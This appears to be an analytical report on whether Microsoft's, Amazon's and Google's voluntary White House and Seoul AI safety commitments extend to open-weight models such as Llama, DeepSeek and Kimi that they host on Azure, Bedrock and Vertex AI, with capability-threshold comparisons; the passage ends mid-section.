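# Whether Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's AI safety pledges cover the open-weight models they host for others

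## The pledges, the clouds and the ways a cloud offers another company's model

Microsoft, Amazon and Google are cloud companies, which rent out computers and sell the use of AI models that run on them. Some of the models are their own, such as Amazon's Nova and Google's Gemini. Many come from other companies, and a good number of those are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run their trained parameters (the "weights"), whatever the licence. Examples include the Llama family, from the American company Meta, and the DeepSeek family, from the Chinese company of the same name.

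Microsoft, Amazon and Google have signed two sets of voluntary promises about AI safety, one at the White House in July 2023 and one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Whether the promises cover a model that the company sells but did not train depends partly on their wording and partly on who does what when a customer uses the model.

### Developer, host, customer and end user

The developer is the company that trained the model, such as Meta for Llama, Mistral AI for the Mistral models, Zhipu (which also trades as Z.ai) for GLM, Moonshot AI for Kimi and Alibaba for Qwen. The host is the cloud company that makes the model available on its own machines. The customer has an account with the host and builds something with the model. For example, a bank might build an assistant for its website. The end user is the person who types a question into that assistant, and may not know which model produces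 the answer or whose machines it runs on.

One company can hold two of these roles. Google hosts other developers' models on Vertex AI and also develops Gemma, an open-weight model family that Amazon hosts on its own service, Bedrock. In November 2026, *Models at a glance*, the catalogue page of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, listed nineteen developers on Bedrock, including Amazon. Microsoft's equivalent of Bedrock is Microsoft Foundry, part of its Azure cloud.

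A developer has less control over a model after releasing its weights. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models closed and can withdraw a model from use, but Meta cannot recall a copy of Llama that somebody has already downloaded. Whoever runs a copy controls it, and when a cloud supplies an open-weight model, who runs it depends on how the cloud offers it.

### Three ways of supplying a model

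With a managed endpoint, the host runs the model on its own machines, and the customer only sends requests and receives answers. The customer usually pays by the token, a fragment of a word. Microsoft calls this serverless deployment and Google calls it "model as a service". All requests pass through the host's systems. Microsoft describes itself as the data processor for the prompts and the output, and Google Cloud gives a 90 per cent discount on text that repeats an earlier request, which requires its servers to handle the text. The host does not necessarily check requests for misuse, and contracts limit what it may do with them. Google, for example, undertakes to process customer data only as the customer instructs. The host can add a content filter, a separate program that checks requests and answers and blocks some of them, but on Azure the customer can turn the default filter off. The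 host can also end the service for one customer or for everybody, although this does not affect copies of the weights elsewhere.

A customer-run deployment also starts from the host's catalogue, but the customer picks the model and launches a private copy on rented machines. Azure's version, "managed compute", puts the weights on dedicated virtual machines and charges for the hours they run. The name can mislead, because Microsoft manages the hardware but the deployment belongs to the customer. Google's version, Model Garden, places the copy inside the customer's own cloud project. Google Cloud says this gives the customer complete control over the path the data takes, and Google recommends this route for customers who have modified a model's weights. The host therefore knows which model it supplied but may not know how the customer has changed it.

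Filtering then falls to the customer. Microsoft sells a filtering service that works with managed compute, but the customer has to connect it and pay for it separately. The customer also decides when to switch the copy off. The host can still take broader steps, such as removing the model from the catalogue or suspending the customer's account.

In the remaining way, the customer bypasses the catalogue, rents bare machines, downloads the weights from a public site and starts the model with a serving program. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reports that Moonshot's technical documentation gives instructions for doing this with Kimi K3, using the free programs vLLM and SGLang. The cloud company sells computing time and need not know that an AI model is running, let alone which one. It has no natural place to read or filter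 requests. Only the customer decides what protections the model gets, though the cloud company can still shut down the machines if it learns of a reason to. Any open-weight model can run this way on any of the three clouds if the customer rents enough hardware.

Azure also offers models that a further company runs. The Microsoft employee who posts as davevoutila (2026) announced in March 2026 that Foundry customers could use open models "hosted on the Fireworks cloud". Fireworks AI specialises in running other developers' models. To the customer, this looks like any managed endpoint on Azure. TechNode reports that for Kimi K3, Microsoft provides the purchasing, identity checks, billing and governance, while Fireworks supplies the software and capacity that run the model. In the terms in *FW-Kimi-K2.6*, the catalogue entry for an earlier Kimi model, Microsoft classes Fireworks on Foundry as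 a "Non-Microsoft Product" and warns that customer data will leave Microsoft's systems. Fireworks is therefore the company that sees requests as they reach the model and can stop the model, while Microsoft can stop selling access.

### The two pledges

The Biden administration announced the White House commitments on 21 July 2023 together with seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The policy archive AGORA holds the fact sheet as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments, ranging from adversarial testing of models to research on societal risks. They are voluntary, and the text sets no penalty for breaking them. The companies said they intended to keep to them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into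 force.

Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability also joined on 12 September 2023, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The text for this second group, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), defines its scope differently from the July version, which contains Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's promises.

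The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea secured the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, from sixteen companies on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The sixteen included all seven companies that had signed at the White House in July 2023. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the other nine: Mistral AI from France, Zhipu from China, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Cohere, IBM and xAI from North America. These commitments are also voluntary. The most concrete one was for each company to publish a safety framework before a further summit in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework describes how a company tests for severe risks and what it does about them.

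More organisations joined on 7 February 2025, three days before that summit, according to the web page for the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, Magic AI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI. They brought the number of signatories to twenty, which matches the figure in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*.

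### Whose signature is at issue

Among the developers of the best-known open-weight models, Meta signed both pledges, while Mistral and Zhipu signed only the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are on neither list, even after the February 2025 additions. MLex describes both MiniMax and Zhipu as backed by Alibaba, but investing in a signatory does not make a company one. DeepSeek has been involved in a parallel set of Chinese commitments, covered in an article cited by METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

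It is easy to confuse whether the developer's pledge covers a model with whether the host's does. Each pledge concerns the conduct of the company that signed it. Meta's, for example, concerns whether Meta assesses the risks of a new Llama before releasing it. When Amazon sells Llama on Bedrock, it remains open whether Amazon's own pledge requires anything of it for the copy it runs, even if Meta has fully kept its pledge.

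DeepSeek signed neither of these two pledges, so only the host's signature could apply to its models. The text of the host's pledge determines what it covers, whoever trained the model, so the missing developer signature does not broaden the host's commitment.

A developer's signature also doesn't show that it has published a safety framework. METR's list shows Mistral, Zhipu and MiniMax among the signatories that had not yet published one, while Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Google had. The copy is undated but names the companies that joined in February 2025, so it dates from then or later. Any of the three may have published a framework since.

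### What each cloud offers

Most of the Chinese models now on the three clouds arrived well after the signings. Amazon added eighteen open-weight models to Bedrock in December 2025, its largest expansion to date according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds 18 fully managed open weight models* (2025). It added six more in February 2026, including versions of DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and Qwen, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026).

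The table shows what was on offer towards the end of 2026. The Bedrock column follows the European Sovereign Cloud edition of AWS's catalogue as of November, and availability can differ by region. The managed models in the Google column come from Google Cloud's list as of October. Microsoft lists its models across many pages of different ages, so the Azure entries are dated individually and are only examples. Microsoft's *Foundry Models の価格*, the Japanese edition of its price list, shows that Azure still sold Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models as managed endpoints in November 2026, but doesn't give the versions. "Partner offer" marks models that the developer itself sells through Azure's catalogue. The developer chooses whether to offer these as managed endpoints or for customers to deploy and run themselves.

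| Family | Developer signed | Azure | Amazon Bedrock (November 2026) | Google Vertex AI (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Both | Managed: Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 3.3 70B (June 2025). Partner offer: Llama 4 Scout, Llama 3.1 405B (April 2026) | Managed: Llama 3 to 3.3, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout | Managed: Llama 3.3, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout. Also customer-run |
| Mistral | Seoul | Managed: Mistral Large 3 (May 2026). Partner offer: Mistral Small 2503 (April 2026) | Managed: Mistral Large 3, Magistral Small, Devstral 2 and others | Customer-run; none on the list of managed open models |
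| DeepSeek | Neither | Managed: V3.1 (May 2026). Through Fireworks: V3.2 (March 2026) | Managed: R1, V3.1, V3.2 | Managed: R1, V3.1, V3.2, V4.1-Flash. Also customer-run |
| GLM | Seoul | Through Fireworks: GLM-4.7, GLM-5 (May 2026), GLM-5.2 (undated) | Managed: GLM 4.7, 5, 5.3 | Managed: GLM 4.7, 5, 5.2 |
| Kimi | Neither | Managed: K2 Thinking, K2.5, K2.6, K2.7 Code (November 2026). Through Fireworks: K3 (July 2026) | Managed: K2 Thinking, K2.5, K3 | Managed: K2 Thinking |
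| Qwen | Neither | Through Fireworks: Qwen3.5 122B and 397B (May 2026) | Managed: several Qwen3 models | Managed: several Qwen3 models. Also customer-run |

Customers can run more models themselves than the table shows. Azure's catalogue includes hundreds of models from Hugging Face, the main public site for open weights, and customers can run these on managed compute. Amazon has a catalogue for customer-run models, SageMaker JumpStart, that is separate from Bedrock. The table has no customer-run entry for GLM and Kimi on Google only because Google Cloud's guide to serving open models does not name them.

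Models in the same family can be open-weight or closed. In June 2025, Microsoft classed Mistral Large as one of Mistral's "premium" models rather than its open ones. Six months later, AWS listed Mistral Large 3 among the open-weight models it was adding. OpenAI keeps most of its models closed but has released the weights of gpt-oss, which all three clouds offer.

Customers can also get the same version of a model under different arrangements. Amazon, which signed both pledges, sells Kimi K3 as a managed endpoint on Bedrock and provides the service that runs it. On Azure, customers can buy K3 through Fireworks. Neither K3's developer nor Fireworks, which operates the model there, signed either pledge, and Microsoft's signature can apply only to its part in selling and administering the service.

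## Whose models the two pledges cover

Neither pledge mentions hosting or models that another company trained. Both use "third-party" only for outside testers and people who report flaws. Any promise Microsoft, Amazon or Google has made about the Llama or DeepSeek models it hosts would have to come from more general words, chiefly "release", "deploy", "systems" and "their".

Both pledges also apply mainly to very capable models. Even those models fall outside a host's pledge if its wording doesn't apply to hosts.

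### The White House commitments

The scope clause in the White House text of July 2023 limits every commitment that mentions "particular models" to models more powerful than the industry frontier, and it does not distinguish models by who trained them. It lists five examples of that frontier: GPT-4 and DALL-E 2 from OpenAI, Claude 2 from Anthropic, PaLM 2 from Google and Titan from Amazon. None came from Microsoft, which was then selling OpenAI's models through Azure. Microsoft would have committed to little by signing if these commitments covered only models the signatory had trained. This isn't decisive, because the commitments applied to future models and Microsoft thought it might train some.

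The preamble can be read either way. It addresses "the companies developing these pioneering technologies", which suggests that the pledge covers models they develop. But it also gives companies a duty to make sure "their products are safe before introducing them to the public", and a Kimi endpoint on Bedrock is a product that Amazon sells.

Two months later, the White House changed the wording for the second group of signatories. Their commitments apply to models more powerful than the best one "produced by the company making the commitment". The drafters evidently had model producers in mind. Read literally, the wording would have the odd effect of covering many of the models hosted by a company whose own models are weak, because they would outperform anything it had made. The September text also has a sentence recognising that responsibilities differ with a company's role in developing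 AI. The July text, which Microsoft, Amazon and Google signed, has no such sentence, and neither version has a clause specifically for hosts.

Four of the eight commitments could apply to a company that hosts a model: red-teaming, bug bounties, marking generated images and audio, and public reports. One cannot apply to published weights, and the other three concern the company's general conduct.

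The first commitment is red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out what harm it could do. Signatories promise a testing regime that draws on independent experts for "all major public releases of new models within scope", but they don't specify whose releases count. Amazon could run the tests on a model it was about to add to Bedrock, since anyone with the weights can check for biological and cyber risks, self-copying or bias. But an open-weight model is usually public before it reaches a cloud, so the developer has already made the release and the host is adding another way to use the model. That distinction is weaker if the host launches the model on the same day as the developer.

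Even if the clause covers hosts, it does not require them to act on red-teaming results. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Ee and O'Brien noted that the text leaves open how red-teaming should affect the decision to deploy a model. A host could therefore find serious dangers in a model and still sell it without breaking this commitment.

The second commitment, to work toward sharing information about risks, mentions no particular model. Signatories promise to establish or join a forum that develops safety standards and "can" help them exchange information about attempts to bypass safeguards. A company that runs managed endpoints may see many such attempts, but this wording doesn't require it to report them.

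The third protects "proprietary and unreleased model weights". Anyone can download Llama's or Kimi's weights, so the host has no secret to protect. A restrictive licence doesn't change this, because the detailed wording covers only unreleased weights. That wording also requires signatories to treat the weights as "core intellectual property for their business", which hardly describes another company's model. Two cases are borderline because the weights are unreleased but aren't the host's intellectual property. A developer might give a host the weights shortly before release so that both can launch together, or a customer might store a modified version on the host's machines.

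Under the fourth commitment, companies either reward people who report weaknesses in "systems within scope" or add AI systems to a bug bounty programme they already run. A managed endpoint is a system in the ordinary sense, and the host can act on a report by changing its content filter without changing the developer's weights. But the second option is loose enough that a company could argue it has met the commitment once its programme includes some AI systems, even if hosted models aren't among them.

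The wording of the fifth commitment best supports including hosts. It covers images and sound created by "any of their publicly available systems within scope", where "their" modifies "systems" rather than "models". The mark must identify "the service or model" that made the content, so a host could name its service and leave out the developer. The clause doesn't affect chat models that only produce text because, as Ee and O'Brien observed, the detailed commitment leaves out text.

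The sixth commitment requires reports on "all new significant model public releases within scope", which again leaves it unclear who makes the release. The reports should include safety evaluations, limitations, effects on societal risks and the results of adversarial testing. The stated reason is that users should understand the AI systems they use, and a customer on Bedrock uses a system that Amazon runs. If the commitment does apply, linking to the developer's report might not satisfy it, because the companies promised to "publish" reports and the developer's report won't describe the host's filter.

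The last two commitments are to research societal risks and to use frontier AI on problems such as climate change and cancer. They apply to the signatory whatever models it hosts, but they don't require it to do anything about any specific model, so they don't help determine whether a pledge covers DeepSeek on Azure.

### The Seoul commitments

In Seoul, the companies pledged to "develop and deploy their frontier AI models and systems responsibly". The UK government text defines frontier AI by what a model or system can do, regardless of its origin. It does not define "deploy" or "system", or give a test for when a model belongs to a signatory.

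Before the numbered paragraphs, the signatories affirm a list of best practices that follows the eight White House commitments almost item by item. However, the red-teaming item covers "frontier AI models and systems" and no longer depends on a new public release, so a host isn't exempt just because the developer released the model first. Still, the companies affirm the practice only in general terms and don't promise to test every model they offer.

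Paragraphs I to IV contain the main duties. Signatories assess the risks of "their frontier models or systems" across the lifecycle, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They set thresholds, the levels of severe risk they would consider intolerable, and check how close a model or system comes to them. They explain how they will keep risks below the thresholds, for example by changing how a system behaves or securing unreleased weights. They also commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risks below the thresholds.

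If these duties applied to Amazon's offer of Kimi K3, Amazon would assess the model before adding it to Bedrock, taking into account how customers would use it there and how well the filters worked. If the risk exceeded its thresholds, Amazon would add protections and reassess, and if the risk was still too high, it would not offer the model on Bedrock. Refusing would not remove the weights from the internet, but the promise concerns what the signatory deploys. The White House text contains no comparable promise to hold a model back.

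In the remaining paragraphs, which support these duties, the companies promise to invest in better methods, assign staff and resources, publish how they are carrying out the commitments and explain what part outsiders play. If a host accepted that its pledge covered the models it hosts for others, it would therefore also have to publish some account of how it assesses them, subject to exceptions for sensitive information.

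### The narrow reading

On the narrow reading, the model-specific promises cover only models the signatory trained. Microsoft (2023) applied this reading to red-teaming in its own commitments, published that July. It promised independent testing of highly capable models it might train itself. For OpenAI's models on Azure, it promised to refer customers to OpenAI's results.

The reading rests first on the word "their". In everyday speech, "Google's models" means Gemini and Gemma, not the copies of Llama on Vertex AI. The Seoul text uses the possessive throughout, from the opening undertaking to the paragraph on risk assessment. The drafters could have written "the models they deploy" instead. The sentence about holding back "a model or system" omits the possessive, but its paragraph begins with "their model or system", so the omission is weak evidence against the reading.

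A company can also call something its own because it sells it. Microsoft offers certain Llama models as "Foundry Models sold by Azure" and licenses them under the customer's Foundry agreement, while stating that Meta trained and developed them. Because the service is Microsoft's but the model is Meta's, this is a stronger argument against the narrow reading of "their systems" than of "their models". Selling a model also doesn't always give the host sole control over it. Under the same terms, xAI can enforce its own usage policy against customers who use its Grok models on Foundry.

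The duties related to training are another reason to think the drafters meant developers. Only a developer can assess a model before training begins or stop training halfway through. A promise that runs "across the AI lifecycle" seems to be written for a single company involved from start to finish. Securing unreleased weights is also a developer's task.

But the drafters used "as appropriate" to qualify the duties before and during training, not the assessment before deployment. A host can carry out that assessment without having trained the model. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* describes a joint safety board with OpenAI that had reviewed several frontier models before release, including GPT-4. The companies set up the board's processes in 2021, so the reviews weren't a response to either pledge, and they relied on a close partnership. A host needs no permission to run its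 own tests on an open-weight model, though it may lack the developer's records of the training data and earlier evaluations.

### Whether public weights make hosting harmless

Another argument for the narrow reading concerns marginal risk, the extra harm that becomes possible because a host offers a model whose weights are already public. If Google removed DeepSeek from Vertex AI, people could still download it. On this view, requiring a host to assess or withhold its copy would burden customers without protecting anyone.

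The strength of the argument depends on the user. A well-funded group with skilled engineers can run its own copy, so it gains little from a managed endpoint, and it would find a host that filters requests or keeps records less attractive. Someone without suitable hardware or the skill to set it up can use a large model through a managed endpoint for the price of a few tokens. Hosting lowers the risk when a business that would otherwise run the model with no filter uses a filtered endpoint instead.

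Amazon can argue that removing a model from Bedrock would achieve little while Azure and Google still offered it, and Microsoft and Google can each argue the same. Each host's contribution may be small even if the clouds together make the model much easier to use. A company that counts only its own contribution will therefore tend to understate the effect of hosting.

The argument also concerns how large a risk is, which the Seoul assessment is meant to find out, so it doesn't show that a host may skip the assessment. A host that thinks a public model adds little danger could record that conclusion and the evidence for it.

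The public availability of a model's weights matters more once a company compares the result with its thresholds. The Seoul text lets companies define thresholds by "deployment contexts" and other risk factors, so a signatory may take existing access into account. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) includes a model's uplift over available tools, including open-weight models, in its risk assessment. A hosted copy of a public model could show almost no uplift, because the same model is already available, and Microsoft could then host it without crossing a threshold. But the answer would depend on whether the assessors compared the hosted copy with the downloadable weights or with a working copy that an ordinary user could run.

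### The broad reading

On the broad reading, a company deploys any model it runs for customers, no matter who trained it. The Seoul text's wording allows this reading, and three features of the situation support it.

The most direct support for including other companies' models is the promise "not to develop or deploy", which a signatory can break by deployment alone. A company can deploy a model it didn't develop, as Amazon does when it runs Llama on Bedrock. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a paper on governing AI after training, also distinguishes developing from deploying and notes that the developer is generally not the company that runs the model for users.

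Under the narrow reading, a developer still needs separate promises for the two acts, because it might finish training a dangerous model and then have to decide whether to release it. The word "or" shows that the drafters distinguished two acts, but it doesn't show that they had two companies in mind. The broad reading needs other evidence for that.

The argument that the pledges cover hosted models rests on the word "systems". When a customer calls a managed endpoint, the host supplies the model weights along with the servers, the software that processes each request, the access controls and, in many cases, a content filter. Two clouds can serve the same model with different filters and so produce different results for the same harmful request. Whatever "their models" covers, this combination is the host's system in an ordinary sense. The Seoul duties apply to a "model or system", so the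 host doesn't need to have trained the model for them to apply.

But every model needs some software and hardware around it. If that is enough to make a system, the phrase "their models" hardly limits which managed services are covered. The argument is therefore strongest where the host adds substantial controls and weakest where it only passes requests to the model. That gives hosts an awkward incentive to add fewer protections, since doing so could reduce their obligations. Reading "system" to include any service the host operates avoids this problem, and nothing in the text rules out that reading.

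The last argument for the broad reading is that the host has control. Heim and colleagues argue that companies supplying computing power can help governments by securing systems, keeping records, verifying conduct and enforcing rules. Ansari thinks this also applies to hosting, because the same companies that rent out machines for training also handle requests to finished models. A host's controls can also outlast a developer's, because further training can remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, while controls outside the model can stay in place.

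Ansari's argument is about who could usefully bear a regulatory duty, not about the wording of these pledges. He also sets out the objection that capable open-weight models can run outside the large clouds, which limits what control through the clouds can achieve. A company's ability to prevent harm doesn't show that it promised to do so, but it does make the broad reading more sensible as an account of what deploying "responsibly" would involve.

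*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also notes that Zhipu is missing a safety framework. A customer who wants to know whether anyone has assessed Zhipu's GLM under a published framework may therefore have only the host to ask. That is a practical reason to want a promise from the host, but this gap on the developer's side doesn't extend the promise the host made either.

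The narrow reading fits the White House commitments better, at least for red-teaming and public reports, because both depend on the release of a new model. The Seoul commitments support the two readings more evenly. Their use of "deploy" with "systems" is a good argument for the broad reading in the case of a managed endpoint, and a host that rejects that reading should explain why the service it sells isn't its own system.

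### The readings applied to each way of supplying a model

The choice of reading matters most for managed endpoints. On the broad reading, the host of a sufficiently capable model takes on the Seoul duties, from risk assessment to refusal, and the White House clauses on systems. On the narrow reading, it has only its general duties, such as joining a safety forum. For example, Google trained Gemma, so Google's pledge can cover it on either reading, but Amazon's pledge can cover the copy on Bedrock only on the broad one.

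The narrow reading is harder to apply if the host changes the model. A company that trains Llama further and sells the result has done some of the development itself. Microsoft assesses a third-party model under its framework if Microsoft's additional training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Below that threshold, the framework can still apply if a law brings the model into scope. Neither pledge sets such a threshold, and even a small amount of training could change how a model responds to dangerous requests.

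The broad reading is much weaker when a customer runs its own copy of a model from the host's catalogue. Because the customer starts and controls the copy, "deploy" describes the customer's act better than the host's. The host does decide whether to list the model and supply the weights. One could call that a public release under the White House text, or require a Seoul risk assessment before the listing. But that would turn the promise not to "deploy" a model into a promise not to distribute it. The host also couldn't ensure that any protections stayed in place after the customer took over.

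If the customer rents bare machines and downloads the weights from elsewhere, neither reading applies to the cloud company, because it has not released or deployed the model. The argument from control over computing power is too broad here, because it would make every program a customer runs the cloud company's own system.

It is less clear who deploys Kimi K3 on Azure, which Fireworks runs and Microsoft sells. Microsoft labels Fireworks on Foundry a "Non-Microsoft Product", which supports the view that Fireworks deploys the system. A customer could argue that Microsoft put the model in its catalogue and controls access to the offer. That makes Microsoft a seller, and the Seoul text has no separate verb for selling. The broad reading is weaker here than for Kimi K3 on Bedrock, where Amazon runs the service itself.

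### How outside scorers treated hosted models

Outside researchers have scored how well companies kept the White House commitments, but mostly on the companies' own models. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into thirty yes-or-no indicators and applied them to sixteen companies, using what the companies had made public by 31 December 2024. Two team members scored each item separately and agreed on 75.6 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. A zero means the team did not find sufficient public evidence, so the company may still have done the work in private.

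Where an indicator depended on a model, they scored the company's flagship: Nova for Amazon, Gemini 1.0 for Google and Phi-4 for Microsoft. They explained that the September text refers to each company's most advanced model, that the July text names several flagships, and that many companies build most of their AI products around the flagship or versions of it. They acknowledged that other models might also be in scope.

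The table gives the number of indicators each company met.

| Commitment | Indicators | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Third-party reporting of flaws | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Marking of images and sound | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
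| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 30 | 20 (66.7%) | 23 (76.7%) | 22 (73.3%) |

These totals give almost no information about a hosted Llama or DeepSeek model. Amazon's perfect score for marking content, for example, includes a point for images because Nova adds a watermark to them, and a point for audio because Nova didn't produce any. Wang and colleagues did not check whether Amazon marked the output of other developers' image or audio models on Bedrock.

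In most places, the scorers gave no credit for work on another company's model. Scale AI, a data and testing company, got no point for the scope of its red-teaming for its tests of OpenAI's GPT-4. When the scorers considered whether Microsoft shared information about its models with governments, they disregarded its offer of OpenAI models on Azure. But under an indicator about content created with the company's own system, they credited Microsoft for a tool that identifies images made with OpenAI's DALL-E through Azure. There they treated an endpoint running another developer's model as Microsoft's system, as the broad reading would, but this was a single indicator, and they didn't present the decision as a general rule about hosting.

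Outsiders have also scored companies on the Seoul commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers twelve companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google. It assesses only their published frameworks, not model cards or research papers, so a good score wouldn't show that a company had assessed any particular model it hosts.

Wang and colleagues criticised the White House for giving nearly the same commitments to companies with very different roles. They recommended tailoring future commitments to each company or to each layer of the supply chain, and naming the companies in each layer. Their example was the White House's 2024 commitments against image-based sexual abuse, in which Meta and Microsoft took on different obligations because they run different platforms.

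## Whether a hosted open-weight model is powerful enough to be in scope

Even if Amazon accepted that its pledges extend to all the models it runs on Bedrock, many of them might not be powerful enough to be covered. Both pledges apply only to models whose capabilities are near or beyond those of the best existing models, though they word this threshold differently.

The White House scope clause covers models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which it defines as more powerful than "any currently released models", including five it names, from GPT-4 to the image generator DALL-E 2. The Seoul text defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model that only equals the leader can therefore meet the Seoul test but not the White House one. Neither text specifies a benchmark,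 a margin or an assessor, so in practice each signatory judges for itself which models qualify.

### What "current" means in the White House text

"Current" can refer to July 2023, when the companies signed, or to the day a new model comes out. On the first reading, a model is in scope if it beats the best model of July 2023, even if better models have come out since. On the second, it has to beat the best model available at its release, so the threshold rises each time a new model beats the previous best.

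The list of named models supports reading the threshold as fixed, since the drafters had little reason to name models that would stop mattering within months. Tim Fist, a fellow at the think tank CNAS, assumed a threshold at GPT-4 when he warned in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the commitments would not apply to any system no more capable than GPT-4. But he wrote three days after the announcement, when both readings put the threshold in the same place.

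However, the names follow an "e.g.", so they may only be examples of the general phrase. The companies also meant the commitments to last until regulation replaced them, and by 2026 "the current industry frontier" would be a strange description of GPT-4.

If the threshold is fixed at GPT-4, the pledge covers more models every year, and a signatory that accepted the broad reading would have to red-team and publicly report on new releases that nobody considers advanced. If the threshold rises as models improve, a model has to surpass the current leader, not just match it, to be in scope.

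The moving threshold also causes a problem specific to hosts. An open-weight model is usually public before a cloud provider adds it, so by then it is one of the "currently released models" it would have to surpass. If hosts make the comparison on the day they list the model, no model that is already public can qualify. The test only makes sense for hosts if they compare the model with what existed just before its developer released it.

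Image generators have a separate threshold. If it is fixed, the promise to mark generated images covers any generator more powerful than DALL-E 2, which is quite broad for any host that accepts the promise. If the threshold rises as generators improve, the promise covers only a generator more powerful than every earlier one.

### What "the most advanced models" means in the Seoul text

The Seoul definition doesn't use the word "current" or name specific models, so the natural reading is that its threshold rises as models improve. The plural in "the most advanced models" is ambiguous, since it could mean whichever single model leads or a group at the top.

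The plural suggests a group, as does "match", because a rule that covered only the leader and its exact equals would rarely cover more than one developer. But the text doesn't specify how large the group is or how far below the leader it extends. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, ranked Kimi K3 third on its general index in July 2026. K3 would be in scope if the group were the top three, but not if only the leader counted. Rankings also go out of date quickly, and by November Artificial Analysis was reporting on newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

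It is also unclear whether a model has to match the leading models in everything. A model that writes code as well as they do but reasons poorly about other subjects matches only some of their capabilities. The words "general-purpose" and "a wide variety of tasks" suggest that this isn't enough, though they don't require a match on every task.

The White House explanation compares a model only with "released" ones. The Seoul definition has no such limit, so an unreleased model could raise the threshold for being in scope without any host knowing.

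### Four hosted models on one index

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough measure of how capable hosted models are. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into one score for general capability, giving more weight to the benchmarks that distinguish best between models. The scale is set so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150, and only the differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch scores a model only if it has at least four benchmark results, and it recalculates the whole index as new results arrive, so scores can shift slightly.

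GPT-4 sets the fixed threshold. In data that Epoch AI published in May 2026 with a comparison of open and closed models, the original March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 126.0 and Claude 2 scores 119.5. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores only 121.8, but the White House text requires a model to beat every released model, so the threshold is the higher GPT-4 score.

The table compares four open-weight models with GPT-4 and with the highest-scoring model available when each came out.

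| Model | Released | Score | Points above GPT-4 | Leader at the time | Points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 129.1 | 3.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0) | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.9 | 13.9 | o1 (142.8) | 3.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 133.1 | 7.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (145.1) | 11.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 25.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro (157.7) | 6.1 |

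All four models are above the fixed White House line, but none is above the moving one. The fixed line is low enough to include fairly small models too, such as Google's Gemma 3 27B, which has 27 billion parameters and scores 131.1.

The fixed line can also separate models in the same family. Llama 3 70B falls below it with a score of 122.7, while Llama 3.3 70B, released eight months later, is above it at 127.5. Even the newer model's position is uncertain, because Epoch's uncertainty range for it, 124.7 to 132.6, includes GPT-4's score. A host that used this line would need a rule for close cases.

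Llama 3.1 405B has the strongest case for meeting the Seoul test. It was one point behind the leader, well within the uncertainty of either score, so it is fair to say that it matched the most advanced model of its day. DeepSeek-R1, which was three points behind, is arguable. Kimi K2.6 would qualify only if "the most advanced models" included a wide group, because it trailed the best models of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Llama 4 Maverick was so far behind that only a very generous definition would include it.

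Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, the newest models Bedrock offered from their developers in November, came out after Epoch compiled these data. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, described K3's preliminary, unofficial score as exactly on the trend for Chinese models. Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra, the leader in September 2026, a score of 167. If the best open-weight model still trailed by about 8 points, as Epoch had measured in the spring, it would have scored about 159. This estimate would have to be more than 30 points too high for the model to fall below GPT-4.

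### How far open-weight models lag

Epoch AI measured the delay for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open-weight model available that day and found the most recent date on which that model would have kept up with the leading model. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted the open model as having kept up if it beat the older leader in at least 5 per cent of recalculations.

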